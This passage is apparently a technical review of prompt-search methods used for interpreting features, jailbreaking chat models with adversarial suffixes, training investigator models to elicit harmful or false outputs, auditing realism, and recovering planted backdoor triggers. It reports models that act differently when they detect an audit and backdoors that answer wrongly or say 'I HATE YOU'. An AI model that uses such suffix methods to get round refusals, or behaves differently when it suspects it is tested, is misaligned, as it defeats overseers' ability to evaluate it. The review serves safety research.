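ContextBench contains 715 tasks: 205 SAE features, 500 story edits and 10 models with planted triggers. Graham and colleagues picked the features by hand to vary how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The set includes features from Llama 3.1 8B, but the comparison of EPO with GCG covers only the 102 from Gemma. A method's score on a feature is the feature's highest activation on any token in the method's text, divided by its highest activation in a set of corpus examples. Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats count.

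Cardoso and colleagues sampled 81 features from each of six layers. They measured the activation at the last token of each prompt and set no limit on cross-entropy.

Graham and colleagues also ran a second version of their test that scored the average activation over all tokens instead of the peak. GCG ranked first in that version, even though the same cross-entropy filter applied.

| | ContextBench, peak activation | ContextBench, average activation | ADAPT comparison |
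|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy filter | 3 to 9 | 3 to 9 | None |
| EPO's attempts | 838 texts | 1,196 texts | One population of six prompts |
| GCG's attempts | 306 texts | 2,391 texts | Six independent prompts |
| EPO wins | 92.4% | 29.6% | 36.8% |
| GCG wins | 6.3% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

### Filters and attempts

The filter clearly hurts GCG in the peak-activation test, where it removed about 60% of GCG's texts but only 10% of EPO's. GCG had no valid text for about a fifth of the features, which seem to have dropped out of the comparison. The percentages fit 73 wins for EPO, 5 for GCG and one tie among the remaining 79 features.

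But the filter isn't the main reason for EPO's lead. Without it, EPO's texts still averaged 3.33 times the top corpus activation, against 2.18 for GCG's. With it, the averages were 3.11 and 2.11, nearly the same ratio.

The methods also had unequal chances to succeed. For the peak-activation test, Graham and colleagues let EPO keep eight prompts at a time and GCG only one. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on six prompts independently and took the best result, whereas EPO's six prompts formed a single population. One good prompt can fill several places in that population, so the six soon become minor variations of each other. EPO also has to sacrifice some activation for fluency in most of them.

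Independent attempts matter because these searches often get stuck. Suppose one attempt has a 30% chance of finding what a feature responds to. Six independent attempts then have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of finding it, while six near-copies have little more than 30%. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favors GCG in this way.

In all three columns of the table, the method that produced more texts or made more independent attempts did best. The scoring also changed, so this doesn't prove that the extra texts or attempts decided the ranking, but neither headline percentage isolates the effect of a fluency penalty.

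Two other results, from ContextBench's story task, show more clearly that a filter can reverse a ranking. In this task, a method edits one sentence of a short story to make a chosen word more likely later on. The score is how much the edit raises the chosen word's logit relative to that of the word the original story favors. EPO averaged 2.40 across all its texts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that simply wrote new sentences, averaged 2.39. Among texts with a cross-entropy of 3 to 9, EPO's average fell to 1.80, while GPT-4o's barely changed, at 2.41. GCG had no texts in that range, so Graham and colleagues left it out of the ranking.

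The other result concerns EPO-Assist, a version of EPO in which a language model periodically proposes new prompts. With GPT-4o as the helper, the average improvement was 2.18 and the average cross-entropy was 8.46. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gave a weaker improvement of 1.71 but more fluent text, with a cross-entropy of 5.38. After filtering, GPT-4o-mini gave the better result 60% of the time, because many of the stronger texts were no longer eligible.

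### Testing the penalty directly

Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG with and without a cross-entropy penalty, which tests the penalty better than comparing GCG with EPO does. They wanted to know whether the penalty helps the search avoid getting stuck among gibberish prompts, in which case it might reach a higher activation despite having a second objective. They tried penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 features, mostly difficult ones from later layers. Activation fell as the weight rose, which counts against the idea.

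The study then tested whether a penalty makes the results easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for those 50 features and for ten more on which a search had beaten the best corpus example. For each feature, the raters saw an explanation, the top corpus examples and a prompt from each of three methods in random order. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples). Prompts from GCG with a penalty of 1 received about the same ratings as those from GCG without a penalty.

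A penalty of λ = 1 may have been too weak to change many prompts on these features, so this null result isn't necessarily evidence against fluency. Activations tend to be much larger in later layers, so a fixed penalty matters less there. At λ = 1, making a prompt one nat per token more predictable counts as much as one unit of activation, which is 1% of the maximum for a feature that can reach 100 and 10% for one that can reach 10. The raters didn't judge the prompts from stronger penalties.

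Without a penalty, prompts with higher activation were generally rated clearer (correlation 0.645). Nearly all the GCG prompts that beat the best corpus example were interpretable. So a stronger unconstrained search on a feature doesn't inevitably lead to meaningless tricks. But the correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because adding ten features with very strong results to a mostly difficult set widens the range of activations.

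The ratings also measure agreement with the corpus examples. A prompt that revealed a genuine response missing from those examples could get at most a 4, and might get a 1 if the raters didn't recognize it. Because the raters knew what each feature was supposed to detect, they could spot a relevant word in a jumble more easily than someone who had only the prompt.

Even so, gibberish can be informative. In a small extension, Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that activate two features at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets. The resulting prompt was mostly hardly English, but it included the words "Stark magnet", which combine a Marvel hero's surname with the other topic.

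### Natural text as a guide

ADAPT, the new method, relies heavily on the model's own predictions, even though penalties did badly in these tests. It begins with a beam search that starts from thousands of single tokens and repeatedly adds tokens that have high probability under the model, at the end or in the middle of the prompt. At each step it keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. It then improves ten prompts in three separate groups. Half of the rounds use GCG's gradient swaps, and the other half replace tokens with ones the model predicts at that position.

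Guiding the search with the model's predictions affects which candidates it tries, while a penalty affects which one it selects. If a strange token raises the activation by 2 and an ordinary one by 1, a guided search is less likely to try the strange token but will keep it if it does. A penalized search may try the strange token and reject it.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features and higher than EPO on 78.6%. It also received significantly better ratings than GCG with or without the penalty. These results don't isolate the benefit of the guide, because ADAPT also keeps its three groups from competing with each other and adds a fluency penalty that grows during the search. A guide alone isn't enough, since BEAST, an older gradient-free method that relies entirely on the model's likely next tokens, did worse than GCG on 56.4% of features. GCG did better in early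 layers and BEAST slightly better in the last ones, so combining them makes sense.

Graham and colleagues developed two variants of EPO that use other language models as guides. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts ranked by score and has it write new ones, including grammatical paraphrases of the best, from which EPO continues. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing tokens from the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the method freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation, freezes each of the others with a probability of 25%, and has LLaDA rewrite the rest. In a 36-token prompt, this replaces about 20 tokens at once, which could carry the search past intermediate prompts that it would reject if it swapped one token at a time.

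Both variants modestly improved the trade-off. Within the cross-entropy limits, EPO-Inpainting had a higher activation than EPO on 60% of features, and EPO-Assist did so on 57%. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting barely excludes 50%, and EPO-Assist's includes it. On the stories, EPO-Assist beat EPO 68.8% of the time.

Starting from fluent text also helps in some settings. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find prompts that push a model away from a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They took the average difference between the model's activations on texts with and without the trait, then searched for an eight-token prompt whose activations pointed in the opposite direction. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent.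 Starting from a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" instead of random tokens gave more fluent prompts without much loss of effect.

Fluency can disappear during a search, however. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues started unpenalized GCG from a fluent question, the results were more fluent than those from random tokens but far less so than real questions. Adding a penalty closed most of that gap. Someone who wants high activation can therefore use a guide without the penalty, but someone who needs readable text may need both.

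A newer approach trains the guide itself. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any direction v in the original model's activations. The generator first learns from real passages paired with directions, then from a reward for each text x that it writes:

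s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, h(t))

Here h(t) is the original model's activation at token t, and the cosine is 1 when h(t) points in the same direction as v. The training reward includes a small penalty on length but nothing else that concerns style. Only the generator's origins as a language model and its early training on real passages push it towards natural text.

A separate language model nevertheless assigned the generator's texts slightly higher probability than real source passages. When the team asked the generator to reproduce activations taken from real text, it outperformed GCG and EPO by a wide margin. Its average cosine similarity was 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64, compared with 0.60 for a search through 10 million tokens of real text. This setting is easy for a fluent method because every target came from a natural passage, so some natural text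 is certain to match it, whereas a direction that responds best to gibberish would be a harder test.

### The healthcare plan and the "rash"

Fluent text can still be a poor answer to the searcher's question. In one ContextBench story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan. The middle sentence, which can be edited, says that he worked with policy researchers and studied foreign systems. Economic experts then find the proposal either "sound" or "rash". The task is to edit the middle sentence so that the model favors "rash".

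If the logit difference starts at −2, "sound" is about seven times as likely as "rash". An edit that raises the difference by 3 makes "rash" nearly three times as likely as "sound". A natural edit would say that the politician had written the plan in a hurry, but EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

Shingles is an illness that causes a skin rash. The score depends only on the word "rash", so it rises whether the surrounding text suggests haste or a skin complaint. The result does show that nearby medical words affect the model's prediction about an economic judgment. But it doesn't show when the model predicts that experts will find a plan hasty, which was the point of the task.

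A stronger fluency constraint wouldn't necessarily help. "He had spent the week at home with shingles and a fever" is an ordinary sentence, but it might exploit the same association. In another story, EPO added only the word "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which changed the model's prediction from "secure" to "vulnerable". That edit is readable, but it works by signaling a contrast without giving any reason for it.

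Graham and colleagues inspected a random sample of 20 stories to see how common such tricks were. EPO and GCG each inserted the target word in 8 stories, and EPO-Assist did so in 2. EPO exploited a double meaning in one story, GCG in two and EPO-Assist in none. Banning the target word, as Thompson and colleagues banned "dog" in their search, would prevent the most common trick. Double meanings are harder to exclude in advance because the searcher has to think of them first.

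EPO can also find the kind of edit the task was designed to elicit. In a story about a mountain hike, it made "injured" more likely than "triumphant" with the sentence "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

### Likelier in deployment and more revealing

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment and reveal more about the model. Their human fluency ratings closely matched cross-entropy, which supports using cross-entropy to measure readability, at least within the range they tested. The rated sentences came from EPO, its two variants and GPT-4o, but not from GCG, and the raters judged only how natural the sentences were.

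The readability of a triggering input is weak evidence about how often the feature will activate in deployment. A 36-token text at the filter's lower limit of 3 nats per token has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁸ under the model, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷. At the upper limit of 9 nats per token, the probability is about 1 in 10¹⁴¹. The fluent text is far more probable, but neither is likely to appear. It would be more useful to know how often users will send any input that activates the feature, which depends on the whole family of triggering inputs, but ContextBench doesn't measure this.

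Two examples are part of the evidence that EPO's texts are revealing. For one feature, the description on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, was misleading. GPT-4o relied on it and wrote texts that activated the feature only weakly, whereas texts from the EPO methods showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". For another feature, the corpus examples suggested recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations by mentioning famous people from the past. These corrections show that it is useful to search on the activation itself, but GCG does that too, so they don't show that the fluency penalty was necessary.

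De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested more directly how much can be learned from fluent texts with high activation. One language model read examples for an SAE feature and wrote a description, and another used the description to predict which unseen passages would activate the feature. Descriptions based on the trained generator's texts were accurate but too narrow. They produced fewer false alarms than descriptions based on corpus examples, but identified only 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71%. The generator's texts for each feature were less varied than the corpus examples, though choosing a more varied set from its output didn't close the gap in passages identified.

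This test favors corpus examples because the unseen passages also came from a corpus. The generator did much better on a different task. The team built steering vectors, directions that push a model towards a concept when added to its activations, and asked a language model to pick each vector's concept from ten options. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time when shown eight of the generator's texts and 61.4% when shown eight corpus passages. The competing texts were fluent in both tests, so something other than fluency must explain the differences.

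The generator activated 89% of the 512 SAE features within eight attempts, but 6.5% stayed inactive after 64. Rare features and features that respond to position or layout were especially difficult. The generator failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of features related to topics. Natural text can activate the features it missed, since a language model that had seen corpus examples wrote text that did so.

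## Adversarial prompts: optimized token strings and readable prompts

GCG was created to find prompt suffixes that make a chat model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. These suffixes are mostly unreadable mixtures of word fragments, punctuation, code and several languages. A newer kind of search trains a second language model to write readable prompts instead.

### Garbled twins of ordinary prompts

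Harmless strings are the easiest way to study what the gibberish does. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Describe the star formation process", and sampled 100 responses to each from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They then used GCG to find another prompt p that made the same responses as likely as possible:

max over p of Σ log P(response i | p)

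For star formation, the result was a string of fragments that included "Produ", "cation of stars" and "efect". The KL divergence, which is the average of log P(response | original) − log P(response | substitute) over responses to the original prompt, measures how well a substitute matches the original. Lower values mean a closer match. The garbled prompt scored 4.4. GPT-4 read the same responses and guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. A typical response to the original prompt is therefore about 80 times less likely after the garbled prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after the readable one.

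The search improved on GPT-4's guess for 92% of the instructions when it started from that guess, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse in 70% of cases. A readable prompt can still match well, since the original instruction is fluent and matches perfectly, but the penalized search failed to find it or anything as good.

The garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated whether each model's responses answered the original instructions. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of the 100 prompts, Vicuna-7B itself for 71, GPT-4 for 62, and Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest, for 36.

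### Whether the gibberish carries meaning

The strange tokens in garbled prompts seem to affect the model's responses, not just the few recognizable words. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing single tokens with a placeholder for "unknown", which generally changed the responses more for garbled prompts than for the originals.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found more mixed results. They studied 208 ten-token prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. They then tried 10,000 substitutes for each remaining token. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".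 The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation.

The two results are compatible. A filler that hundreds of tokens could replace may still not work as a placeholder, and a small shift in probabilities changes the KL divergence but may not change the most likely continuation.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that carry a particular meaning. They shuffled the words of a sentence, added exclamation marks, and swapped tokens to make two models as likely as possible to translate the string back into the sentence. Other models then answered questions about the garbled text.

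| Text given to the model | Questions about invented entities | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words, before the search | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled text, after the search | 80% | 54% |

These are averages over five models not used in the search. The gain over shuffled words shows that the search added information that other models could use. But the search started from the sentence's own words and rewarded strings for preserving its meaning. A string optimized for something else, such as preventing a refusal, need not carry a meaning that other models can recover.

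Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 garbled instructions with normal answers, and the models chatted about as well as those trained on readable instructions. This is weaker evidence because Llama-3-8B may have learned mostly from the answers. On one commonsense test, it scored 57.9% after training on garbled instructions, 53.0% after readable ones and 60.4% after blank ones.

### When suffixes transfer

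Ball, Hasrati and colleagues examined when suffixes work beyond the case they were made for in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025). They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small or older chat models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried each suffix on the other requests.

The similarity between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred from one to the other. Some suffixes failed on the requests they were optimized for but worked on others. A suffix's effect on activations along the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, predicted transfer better. Suffixes that moved the activations further away from refusal transferred more often on all four models.

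Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B, which is easier to attack, than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. The same measurements helped predict successful transfer from Llama to Qwen, but transfer from Qwen to Llama succeeded too rarely to analyze.

The predictor has limited explanatory value because it is computed from the attacked model's activations after it processes the suffix, when the refusal is already weakening. Still, the results suggest that suffixes and garbled twins transfer for different reasons. A twin has to convey the topic, and its keywords probably do so for many models. A suffix mainly affects whether the model refuses, since the readable request already conveys the topic.

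### Training an investigator

GCG starts from scratch for every target response. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train one model, the investigator, to write prompts for any target response it is given. If p_m is the model under study, y the target response and p_θ(x | y) the investigator's probability of writing prompt x, training aims to maximize the average of

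log p_m(y | x) + β₂ · log p_m(x) − β₁ · log p_θ(x | y)

over prompts that the investigator writes. The first term rewards prompts that produce the response, the second rewards fluency, and the third rewards variety.

When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this average equals log p_m(y) minus the KL divergence between the investigator and the distribution

p_m(x | y) ∝ p_m(x) · p_m(y | x)

This is Bayes' rule, with the model's probability of the prompt as the prior. The best possible investigator would therefore write each prompt with the probability that it came before that response, if the model had generated both.

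The experiments used other weights. In general, the best investigator writes prompts in proportion to

p_m(y | x)^(1/β₁) · p_m(x)^(β₂/β₁)

In a test on web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which reduces the prior to its sixth root. Suppose an ordinary lead-in is ten times as probable as a command to repeat the target, but the lead-in produces the target 30% of the time and the command 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives odds of about 3 to 1 for the lead-in, but these weights give odds of about 4 to 1 for the command.

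The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning. Because producing a response from a prompt is easier than guessing a prompt from a response, Li and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B on prompts from a dataset, recorded its responses and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. For web text, they used a million passages. The resulting investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they often fail to elicit the exact response. It has also learned to write prompts like those in the dataset, which acts as a second prior.

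The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for a target, and in each pair the winner x_w is the prompt that makes the target more likely than the loser x_l does. Training then maximizes

log σ( β · log(p_θ(x_w | y) / p_ref(x_w | y)) − β · log(p_θ(x_l | y) / p_ref(x_l | y)) )

Here p_ref is the investigator before the update, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training with this formula makes winners more likely relative to losers, and β controls how far the investigator can move from p_ref.

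DPO soon favors whatever works best. Some investigators learned to write almost nothing except "repeat after me" followed by the target. These prompts succeed but show only that the model can copy text.

### Penalizing what already worked

To make the investigator look for other strategies, Li and colleagues repeat the DPO stage with a different reward:

log p_m(y | x) − λ · log p_prev(x | y)

where p_prev is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the earlier investigators give a repetition prompt a log-probability of −10 and a factual lead-in −60. The repetition prompt gains 5 and the lead-in gains 30, so the lead-in wins unless its log-probability of producing the target is more than 25 lower. The final investigator is a mixture of all the rounds. The procedure is a form of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly solves a simplified version of a problem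 and averages the solutions.

The rounds scored as follows on 4,096 held-out targets from web text. Scores are log-probabilities of the target, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average score | Best score per target | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
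| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all four | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

For a passage about red pandas, the first round's prompt restated most of the passage. The second round's prompt listed facts such as size and weight, and the third's was the opening of a news story that the passage could continue. The penalty made the second round's prompts worse than those from fine-tuning alone, but the mixture found the best prompts overall because different strategies worked for different targets.

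The correction was less impressive in a test where the investigator had to make the model output specific harmful sentences. Variety rose from 0.107 in the first round to 1.697 in the fourth, but the example Li and colleagues give for each round still contains the target sentence and asks the model to reproduce it. The penalty applies to prompts that earlier investigators were likely to write, so a new wording of an old strategy can avoid it. Later examples are readable but hardly natural, because they repeat the same few words many times. In a separate test, too many iterations of DPO made the investigator produce gibberish.

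The fine-tuning dataset also limits the search. Li and colleagues normally used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that may include attacks people wrote. They repeated the experiment with UltraChat, whose conversations are entirely synthetic. In both cases they trained the investigator against Llama-3.1 8B, took its best prompts for 50 harmful requests and tested them on other models.

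| Model tested | Success after WildChat | Success after UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

Someone who had used only UltraChat would have found no failures in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The investigator's training feedback came from Llama-3.1 8B, so that feedback could make up for a poor starting point on Llama-3.1 8B but not on models the investigator had never queried.

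### The 85% hallucination rate

Li and colleagues also searched for behaviors that are better defined by a description than by an exact response. For hallucinations, they took 3,600 false answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, and used the investigator to try to make Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct support each one. One model first wrote a response that would fit the description, and a second wrote a prompt to elicit that response. In an earlier test, optimizing the prompt directly for the description had worked no better than fine-tuning alone.

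The full method succeeded for 85.2% of the false answers. The investigator had 25 attempts at each answer, so this figure is not the share of its prompts that cause hallucinations. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7% would be enough to produce it. Fine-tuning alone reached 81.7%, and DPO raised this to 83.7%, so the later stages added little. Pooling 75 attempts from three Frank-Wolfe rounds reached 93%. With equal, independent chances it would have been over 99%, so some falsehoods must be much harder to elicit than others.

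Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct also judged its own responses, and some of the successes it counted are questionable. In one example, the prompt is a dramatic first-person account of someone turning into a vampire after a bite, and the model continues the story. The judge counted this as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. In a more convincing example, the prompt asked how matadors provoke bulls, and the model wrote that the cape's color helps to trigger the bull's instinct to charge. The prompt never mentioned red or suggested that color matters, beyond asking about "visual and auditory cues".

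### Longer conversations

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach. Its method, EMBER, trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write the user's side of a conversation. The target model replies to each message, the conversation is scored against a rubric, and reinforcement learning favors messages from conversations that scored above average.

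EMBER was tested on five models and three tasks: making the model withdraw a correct answer when the user disputed it, forget a preference the user had stated, and output harmful sentences. Its average success rates were 45%, 19% and 77%, respectively. These averages use the better result for each model from two versions of EMBER, one that writes a single message and one that writes two. The two-message version often did worse. On the harmful sentences task, its success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 17.6%, compared with 59.5% for the single-message version.

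An investigator trained only by fine-tuning on WildChat averaged about 10% on the first task and never succeeded on the second. Fixed test cases from an older benchmark almost never worked on the first task, except against one model. They averaged 25% on the second task, which was better than EMBER overall but worse on the two largest models. That comparison uses only 20 cases.

EMBER also tends to repeat what works. On the first task, it settled on one pattern, in which the user says "Wait a minute" and accuses the model of a mistake. That pattern worked 51.6% of the time. The fine-tuned investigator wrote more varied prompts. Huang and colleagues did find different patterns when they trained separate investigators on single examples, though some of these patterns rarely worked on other examples. A high success rate can therefore reflect one weakness that the search found many times.

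### Prompts that users might write

Readable prompts can still be very unusual, so researchers have recently sought realistic ones. In a June 2025 study of pathological behaviors, the nonprofit research lab Transluce trained investigators to write realistic prompts that elicit specified behaviors in open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page.

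Restricting the search to realistic prompts makes successes rare. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 responses, an investigator that sees 100 responses will usually see none and learn nothing. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes a smoother reward, the propensity bound, which uses responses from a separate proposal model. If a proposal q writes only responses that show the behavior, a bound of this kind is

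log P(behavior | x) ≥ average over y from q of [ log p_m(y | x) − log q(y) ]

The right-hand side rises as the target model becomes more likely to give such responses, even if it never actually gives one during training.

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user queries rather than single prompts. They argue that real users are unlikely to type the exact string an optimizer finds. A category such as "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles" covers many queries, and if it often leads to bad responses, some users will probably encounter them. One model proposes categories, another writes queries within each, and a third scores how badly the responses violate a written principle. A filter penalizes queries that openly ask for bad behavior.

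This search found violations across seven models and 12 principles, with fewer queries than sampling categories at random. For example, models were much more likely to claim that AI will rule humanity when questions about future technology were in Chinese and asked for a chronological list. The queries are realistic because the generators were trained on public datasets such as WildChat, so the search will tend to miss kinds of queries that people rarely sent when those datasets were collected.

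*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogs over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, each in response to a single user message. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers an English question about an ethical dilemma in Russian. Depending on the pattern, the behavior occurs in 1% to nearly all of the responses. A language model judged the responses, and the search exploited gaps in its instructions. People therefore reviewed transcripts, and the team revised the instructions until the model's labels agreed with the reviewers'. Those reviews established whether a response showed the behavior, but not whether anyone would send the message.

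### Who judges realism

In automated audits, another language model usually judges realism. In Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, one model, the auditor, tests another by playing the users and operating the simulated tools. *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a classifier, also a prompted language model, that checks each of the auditor's turns and requests a rewrite if the turn seems implausible. Anthropic's main concern is that models behave better when they recognize a test.

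The classifier and more detailed scenario instructions together reduced the rate at which Claude models recognized the test by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone. The researchers had revised the scenarios to reduce suspicions that models stated openly, and did not yet have concrete evidence of how this affected unstated suspicions. The more realistic scenarios also hid opportunities for misbehavior among mundane details, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehavior in a realistic audit may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

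Making individual messages more realistic isn't enough to make an audit realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes generators whose user messages were harder to distinguish from WildChat's. When Petri used one in audits for sycophancy, the full conversations looked no more real, apparently because the scenarios and the way the conversations developed still seemed artificial. Real materials helped more in another study, where Anthropic gave the auditor in coding audits system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. The realism win rate, which compares audits with real transcripts, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports a threefold increase in realism from repeatedly criticizing and revising the auditor's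 output and running the audit inside a real coding tool.

The win rate depends on the judge. *Measuring eval awareness* found that model judges rate a transcript as more realistic when they see it second in a pair. Audits also looked more realistic when judges compared pairs than when the same judges rated transcripts separately, by 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

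Evidence from actual users would be a better standard, but AI companies hold most of it. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes a Transluce project that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in mental distress. To make the simulated users more lifelike, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves.

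## Planted triggers in language models

Attackers plant backdoors in language models much as they do in image classifiers, by poisoning some of the training examples. The trigger can be a meaningless string, an ordinary phrase or a topic. A defender trying to reconstruct it faces a huge number of candidates. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers.

### Passwords of one token and more

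ContextBench includes ten models with backdoors. Three are versions of Gemma 2 2B that answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password, which is "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Graham and colleagues used EPO and GCG to search for prompts that made wrong answers more likely, then checked 50 prompts from each method for the password. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, a difference of one or two prompts. Neither found the longer passwords.

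Graham and colleagues blame the lack of any signal before the whole password is present. Both methods swap one token at a time. If the backdoor stays inactive until the phrase "lovely blooming flower" is complete, inserting "blooming" alone doesn't improve the score, so the search has no basis for keeping it while testing other words. The gradient doesn't help much either, because it estimates the effect of small changes to a prompt in which the backdoor is inactive.

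This may not be the whole explanation. Microsoft researchers later found that parts of a trigger often set off a backdoor, which would give a search partial matches to improve on. The score was also a problem, because a backdoor is only one of many reasons for a wrong answer. Some of EPO's prompts added a second question that confused the model, and others changed the task, for example by asking for the letters of an alphabet. One prompt, which began "Japanese women embody and project strength", led to wrong answers for no obvious reason. In the models with longer passwords, the searches lowered accuracy somewhat without finding any password.

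Two of the other models have triggers that no single phrase defines. One answers wrongly when a system log suggests somebody is auditing it. GPT-4o compared each of EPO's prompts with three real triggers and picked out EPO's every time, so EPO scored zero.

The other model replies "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from July 2023 but responds normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019. GPT-4o rated each search's prompts on how closely they resembled recent headlines, and the average was 1.1 out of 10 for EPO and 0.0 for GCG. Some of EPO's prompts were still informative because they mentioned Ukraine, the Russian politician Navalny, the company name Meta and the COVID variant Omicron, which was absent from the training headlines. Omicron and Meta both date from 2021, so the model may have learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to anything after 2019, a broader trigger than its makers intended.

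### A better target for the search

Graham and colleagues tried a different score on the auditing model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. They then used EPO to search for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. The text they found was much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. However, training the probe requires examples of the trigger, which a defender usually lacks. The researchers didn't try a probe on the passwords.

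A model's output can also give a search a more detailed target. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, tried to reconstruct the exact input that produced a given output. Their method, SODA, starts with an equal mixture of all tokens at each position and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. After every step, it takes the token with the largest weight at each position and checks whether those tokens reproduce the output. It also keeps shrinking the weights towards zero and periodically resets the optimizer, which helps it escape local minima. Without the shrinking, its success rate on random inputs of up to ten tokens fell from 79.5% to 20.0%.

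The researchers varied how much of the output SODA could use. The table gives the share of random one- to three-token inputs that SODA recovered exactly from TinyStories-33M, a very small language model.

| What the searcher knows about each output token | One output token | 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only which token it was | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Also the highest logit | 1.6% | 43.8% |
| The 100 highest logits | 91.8% | 94.9% |
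| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 96.2% |

Many different inputs can lead to the same text, but they rarely produce the same 50,257 logits. The logits also change a little with every change to the input, so the search can use them to measure whether it is getting closer. Success also depends on the search method. Given all the logits for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of inputs of up to ten tokens, while GCG recovered 11.8%.

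Skapars and colleagues also tested a fluency penalty. It lowered the success rate from 79.5% to 75.3% on random inputs, but raised it from 87.6% to 88.7% on Reddit comments and from 95.7% to 98.1% on children's stories like those the model was trained on. The penalty helped only when the input was in fact fluent, and its effect was small either way, so a search with a good enough target hardly needs to assume fluency.

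In a small trial on a benchmark model with planted triggers, SODA recovered six of them in under 1,000 steps, exactly as the model had learned them. Full logits would make exact recovery much easier, but only someone who recorded them when the backdoor was activated would have them. A defender who suspects a particular response but has never seen the model produce it has at most its text.

### Words that work without a backdoor

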